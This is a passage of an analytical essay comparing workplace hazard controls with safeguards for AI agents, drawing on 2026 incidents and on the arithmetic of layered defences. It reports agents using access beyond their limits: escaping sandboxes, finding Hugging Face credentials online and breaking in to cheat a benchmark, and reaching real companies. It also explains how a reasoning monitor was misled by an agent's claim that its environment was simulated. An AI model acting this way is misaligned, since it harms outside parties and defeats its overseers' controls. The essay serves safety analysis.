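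A strict rule can also work very well. A Norwegian metal company made eye protection compulsory and dismissed workers who ignored two warnings. Eye injuries fell 93 per cent, from 6.09 to 0.42 per million working hours, and stayed low over ten years. The policy combined the bottom two levels of the hierarchy. The study had no comparison group, but such a large and lasting drop is hard to explain by chance. An agent has no job to lose, so a company that wants a similar effect needs software that blocks the action or ends the run.

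Most comparisons between levels come from different studies of different hazards, so engineering controls may look better partly because researchers tested them on hazards that are easy to design out. One study of nail guns largely avoids this problem because it tracked both a safer trigger and safety training among the same kind of builders. Over four years, as both spread, injuries per hour of use fell by 43 per cent. In each year, the trigger reduced injuries across the workforce more than the training did.

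Training has the more specific weakness that it may change behaviour without reducing harm. *A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training* (Robson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2012) covers 22 randomised trials published between 1996 and 2007. It reports effects in standard deviations so that trials with different scales can be compared. In the six better-quality trials that measured behaviour, trained workers acted more safely, with a large median effect of 1.09 standard deviations. In the five that measured injuries, illnesses or symptoms, the median effect was −0.04, or practically zero.

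Training may still prevent some injuries. Two-thirds of the courses consisted of a single session, several trials measured aches rather than accidents, and six months is a short time to count rare events. Three of the six behaviour trials relied on workers' own reports, which may exaggerate the improvement. Robson and colleagues advise companies to keep training their staff but not to expect a large effect on health.

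AI developers face the same gap between behaviour and harm. A safety test measures only what a model does in that test, just as a questionnaire measures only what a worker claims to do. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor in most of OpenAI's tests but worse in AISI's simulated supply-chain attack. Still, a developer's training changes the model and reaches every copy, so it may well achieve more than an hour-long talk on safe lifting does for workers.

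### Where the comparison with workplaces fails

NIOSH lists preventing interference by users among the features of the best engineering controls. This is much harder to achieve with AI agents than with ordinary machinery. A guard on a saw has to withstand a careless worker, and perhaps one who removes it to save time, but an agent can itself look for a way round its safeguards. OpenAI closed the flaws that its agents had used by early July, and within days the agents got out again through a different one.

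A sandbox that held one model may not hold a more capable one, whereas a machine guard that was adequate last year is usually still adequate now. The workplace evidence therefore supports engineering safeguards for AI agents only if somebody keeps attacking them with the newest model and repairing the weaknesses this exposes.

Elimination is less prone to this problem, because an agent can't find a flaw in a connection that doesn't exist. But a company may believe it has removed an agent's access when it has only removed the obvious route. For example, OpenAI's agents started without credentials for Hugging Face but found some online.

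NIOSH also wants controls not to disrupt the work process. Many agent safeguards don't meet that standard. In one comparison, an agent completed about a third fewer tasks with CaMeL than without it. A company that loses that much work may well remove the safeguard, just as a hurried worker might remove a machine guard.

### Safeguards in the 2026 incidents

The table below compares the safeguards in seven cases. "Tested" means that somebody tried the remedy on a recording or replay of the case. "Claimed" means that the developer reports a remedy without publishing a test of it on that case. "Inferred" means that the remedy follows from how the incident happened. Everything in the two middle columns is claimed, since it comes mainly from the organisations that ran the agents.

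| Case | Safeguards present | What failed | What would probably have stopped or reduced the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Intended network isolation; safety training | Both | Closed connection (inferred); live monitor (tested); operator's note about the target (tested) |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Intended network isolation; safety training | Both | Closed connection (inferred); live monitor (tested); plain statement that the machine was online (tested) |
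| Anthropic, internal research model | Intended network isolation; safety training | Both, though the agent eventually stopped | Closed connection (inferred); live monitor (tested); permission to give up (tested) |
| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 | Intended network isolation; a command to end the task | Both | Closed connection (inferred); a working command to end the task (inferred) |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face attack | Sandbox; network limits; an alert that staff reviewed | The sandbox, the separation between runs and the response to the alert | Read-only software packages (inferred); newer monitoring (tested) with a prompt stop (inferred) |
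| AISI, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Separation from AISI's own systems; safety training; security alerts | Safety training | Closed network with tools supplied (inferred); warning about real people (tested on Mythos 5) |
| Anthropic, false police tip | Safety training; written limits on logins, purchases and personal data | Training, and limits that did not mention forms | Saved copy of the website (inferred); new blocking tools (claimed) |

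Anthropic ran the tests of monitors itself, trying several safeguards on the three incidents it had reported in July. It found that its new live monitors catch the behaviour "reliably". The classifiers it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents, and auto mode would have blocked two. Monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run caught two but missed the Mythos 5 case.

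These results are encouraging, but they somewhat overstate how well the monitors work, because Anthropic already knew what had happened when it built the live ones. The result for Fable 5's classifiers is also less useful than it sounds, because testers switch such classifiers off to see what a model can do. A monitor that is given the scope of the exercise is more practical.

Most rows of the table include closing the agent's internet connection, and its effect is always inferred rather than tested. In Anthropic's incidents, an agent without a connection couldn't have reached a real company, so the inference doesn't need a replay to confirm it. An inference like this is sometimes better evidence than a test, because a replay shows only what a model did in that replay. The inference is weaker for OpenAI, which also intended its agents to stay offline. To close the connection, OpenAI would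 have had to remove or redesign a service that its agents used for their work.

Prompt wording worked surprisingly well as a safeguard in the replays, but the writer already knew what the agent was about to do wrong. A tester writing the prompt beforehand would have had to guess the mistake, and would need a different sentence for each model.

Every remedy in the table benefits from hindsight, because each one responds to a failure that has already been studied. The table also leaves out cases in which a safeguard worked, since these rarely become incidents. On 9 July, for instance, OpenAI's network controls blocked a direct connection from one agent. Crosley reports in *OpenAI's Agent Broke Into Hugging Face to Cheat a Benchmark* that a list of permitted connections also kept the agents out of Hugging Face's production database. This is a second-hand account on a personal blog, but it suggests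 that the same attack can defeat one engineering safeguard and fail against another. Without a count of such successes, nobody can calculate from the incidents how often any kind of safeguard fails.

Independent checks cover only part of the largest case. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July. Redwood Research adds that it did not see OpenAI's report before publication and that its investigation did not include checking the report's claims. The alert that staff reviewed came on 27 June, so that entry depends on OpenAI's word. OpenAI has little reason to invent a warning that it missed, though it could have understated how clear the warning was.

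### Was the sandbox or the model to blame?

These incidents have led to a dispute about what most needs fixing. Some people think the laboratories built bad sandboxes and should build better ones. Others think a model willing to do harm will eventually come across a gap in any sandbox, so its behavior has to improve too.

Anthropic made the best case that the sandbox was at fault in its July report, before it revised its diagnosis. Its agents were following orders to attack, and the same behaviour inside a closed exercise would have harmed nobody. They needed little skill to get into the real companies, using what Anthropic calls "basic techniques" and finding no complex flaws.

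Engineers can also check their repairs. A program can check in minutes whether a test machine can reach the internet, while a developer needs tens of thousands of realistic runs to show that a model rarely fails. Anthropic admits that its testing before release "did not anticipate" these incidents. It had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within its scope. If a laboratory can't foresee which situations will bring out a model's worst conduct, relying on the model to behave well seems unwise.

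OpenAI's agents found flaws that nobody knew about, and an engineer can't run a quick check for an unknown flaw. Many agents also can't work in a closed sandbox. The restaurant's agent has to reach the bank, and the agent that took Georgia's vote data without paying was doing ordinary research on the live web. Such agents always need some outside access, and how they use it depends partly on their training.

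A laboratory may run hundreds of thousands of tests, so even rare misuse adds up, which is a reason to improve the model as well as the sandbox. Suppose that a sandbox has a gap in one run out of 100, and that an agent misuses a gap half the time it meets one. Harm then occurs in one run out of 200, or about 1,000 times in 200,000 runs. Making gaps ten times rarer would reduce that to about 100, and so would training that makes misuse ten times rarer. Doing both would reduce it to about 10.

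Anthropic now accepts much of this argument and holds that Claude "should behave appropriately when other layers fail". OpenAI similarly argues that preventing future incidents will take sustained work on alignment and security safeguards that operate as fast as the agents do.

In Anthropic's simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had the same gap in the sandbox as Mythos 5 but took severely harmful actions less than half as often. The model therefore makes a large difference even when the sandbox doesn't change.

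Those who blame the sandbox can answer that the newer models still took harmful actions in roughly 30 per cent of runs, far too often to rely on them. That rate may not reflect how the models would behave on a real system, because according to Anthropic they took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. They might behave better on a real system, or they might wrongly claim that it was simulated too, as Mythos 5 did.

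The calculation above also assumes that an agent's chance of finding a gap is unrelated to its chance of misusing one. That roughly fits Anthropic's incidents, where the connection was open whether or not an agent looked for it, but not OpenAI's, where the agents found the gaps by searching for them. An agent that stops when a connection is refused will rarely discover an unknown flaw, so training it to stop at barriers lowers both the number of gaps it finds and the chance that it misuses one. This is probably the strongest reason to improve the model as well as the sandbox, and it applies most to more capable models.

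Laboratories should not delay repairs to the sandbox until their models behave better, because the delay would leave outsiders exposed. Anthropic could close the sandbox's connection at once, but it still can't name a single root cause of the biased reasoning it found in Mythos 5.

### The arithmetic of layers

Laboratories usually respond to such uncertainty with several layers of defence. Suppose that three layers each miss 10 per cent of harmful actions and that their failures are independent, so that a miss by one does not change the chance of a miss by another. All three then miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent, of harmful actions, which is about 100 in every 100,000.

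Now suppose that a shared fault defeats all three layers 2 per cent of the time. If *s* is the rate of the shared fault, *m* the share that each layer misses otherwise, and *n* the number of layers, then:

> Share of harmful actions that get through = *s* + (1 − *s*)*m*^*n*

With these figures, the probability that an attempt gets through is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1 per cent. That is about 2,100 of the 100,000 attempts, 21 times as many as before. Almost all of them get through because of the shared fault, so adding more layers of the same kind hardly helps.

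| Arrangement | Harmful actions that get through |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers, each missing 10% | 0.1% |
| The same layers with a 2% shared fault | 2.1% |
| A fourth layer added, with the same shared fault | 2.0% |
| Three layers that each miss 5%, with the same shared fault | 2.0% |
| Three layers that each miss 10%, with a 1% shared fault | 1.1% |

In the 2026 incidents, single faults weakened several safeguards at once. The misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular weakened the network limit, the written instructions and the human checks. Similarly, OpenAI left most of its many safeguards out of the test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

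A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can also repeat the agent's mistakes. The monitor in the Mythos 5 case missed the problem because it accepted the agent's written reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. The bias that led the agent to publish the package therefore also misled the monitor. Auto mode's classifier doesn't see an agent's explanations, so they can't mislead it in this way. Running both kinds of monitor is likely to help more than running two that read the same text.

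Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands in Claude Code provides a rare measurement of how layers of safeguards overlap. The automatic check let through 116 commands, and the testers caught six of them. They would have caught about 16 if their refusals had been unrelated to the check's decisions. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and a likely explanation is that commands that look innocent to software often look innocent to people too.

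Few other figures of this kind exist. If a laboratory publishes only a separate miss rate for each layer, outsiders cannot work out the combined miss rate. The laboratory could measure how much the misses overlap by replaying the same harmful actions against every layer and recording which ones each layer missed. This test would still leave out faults that nobody has thought of, such as a false belief about the network that the whole team shares. To find those, the laboratory needs people who had no part in building the layers.
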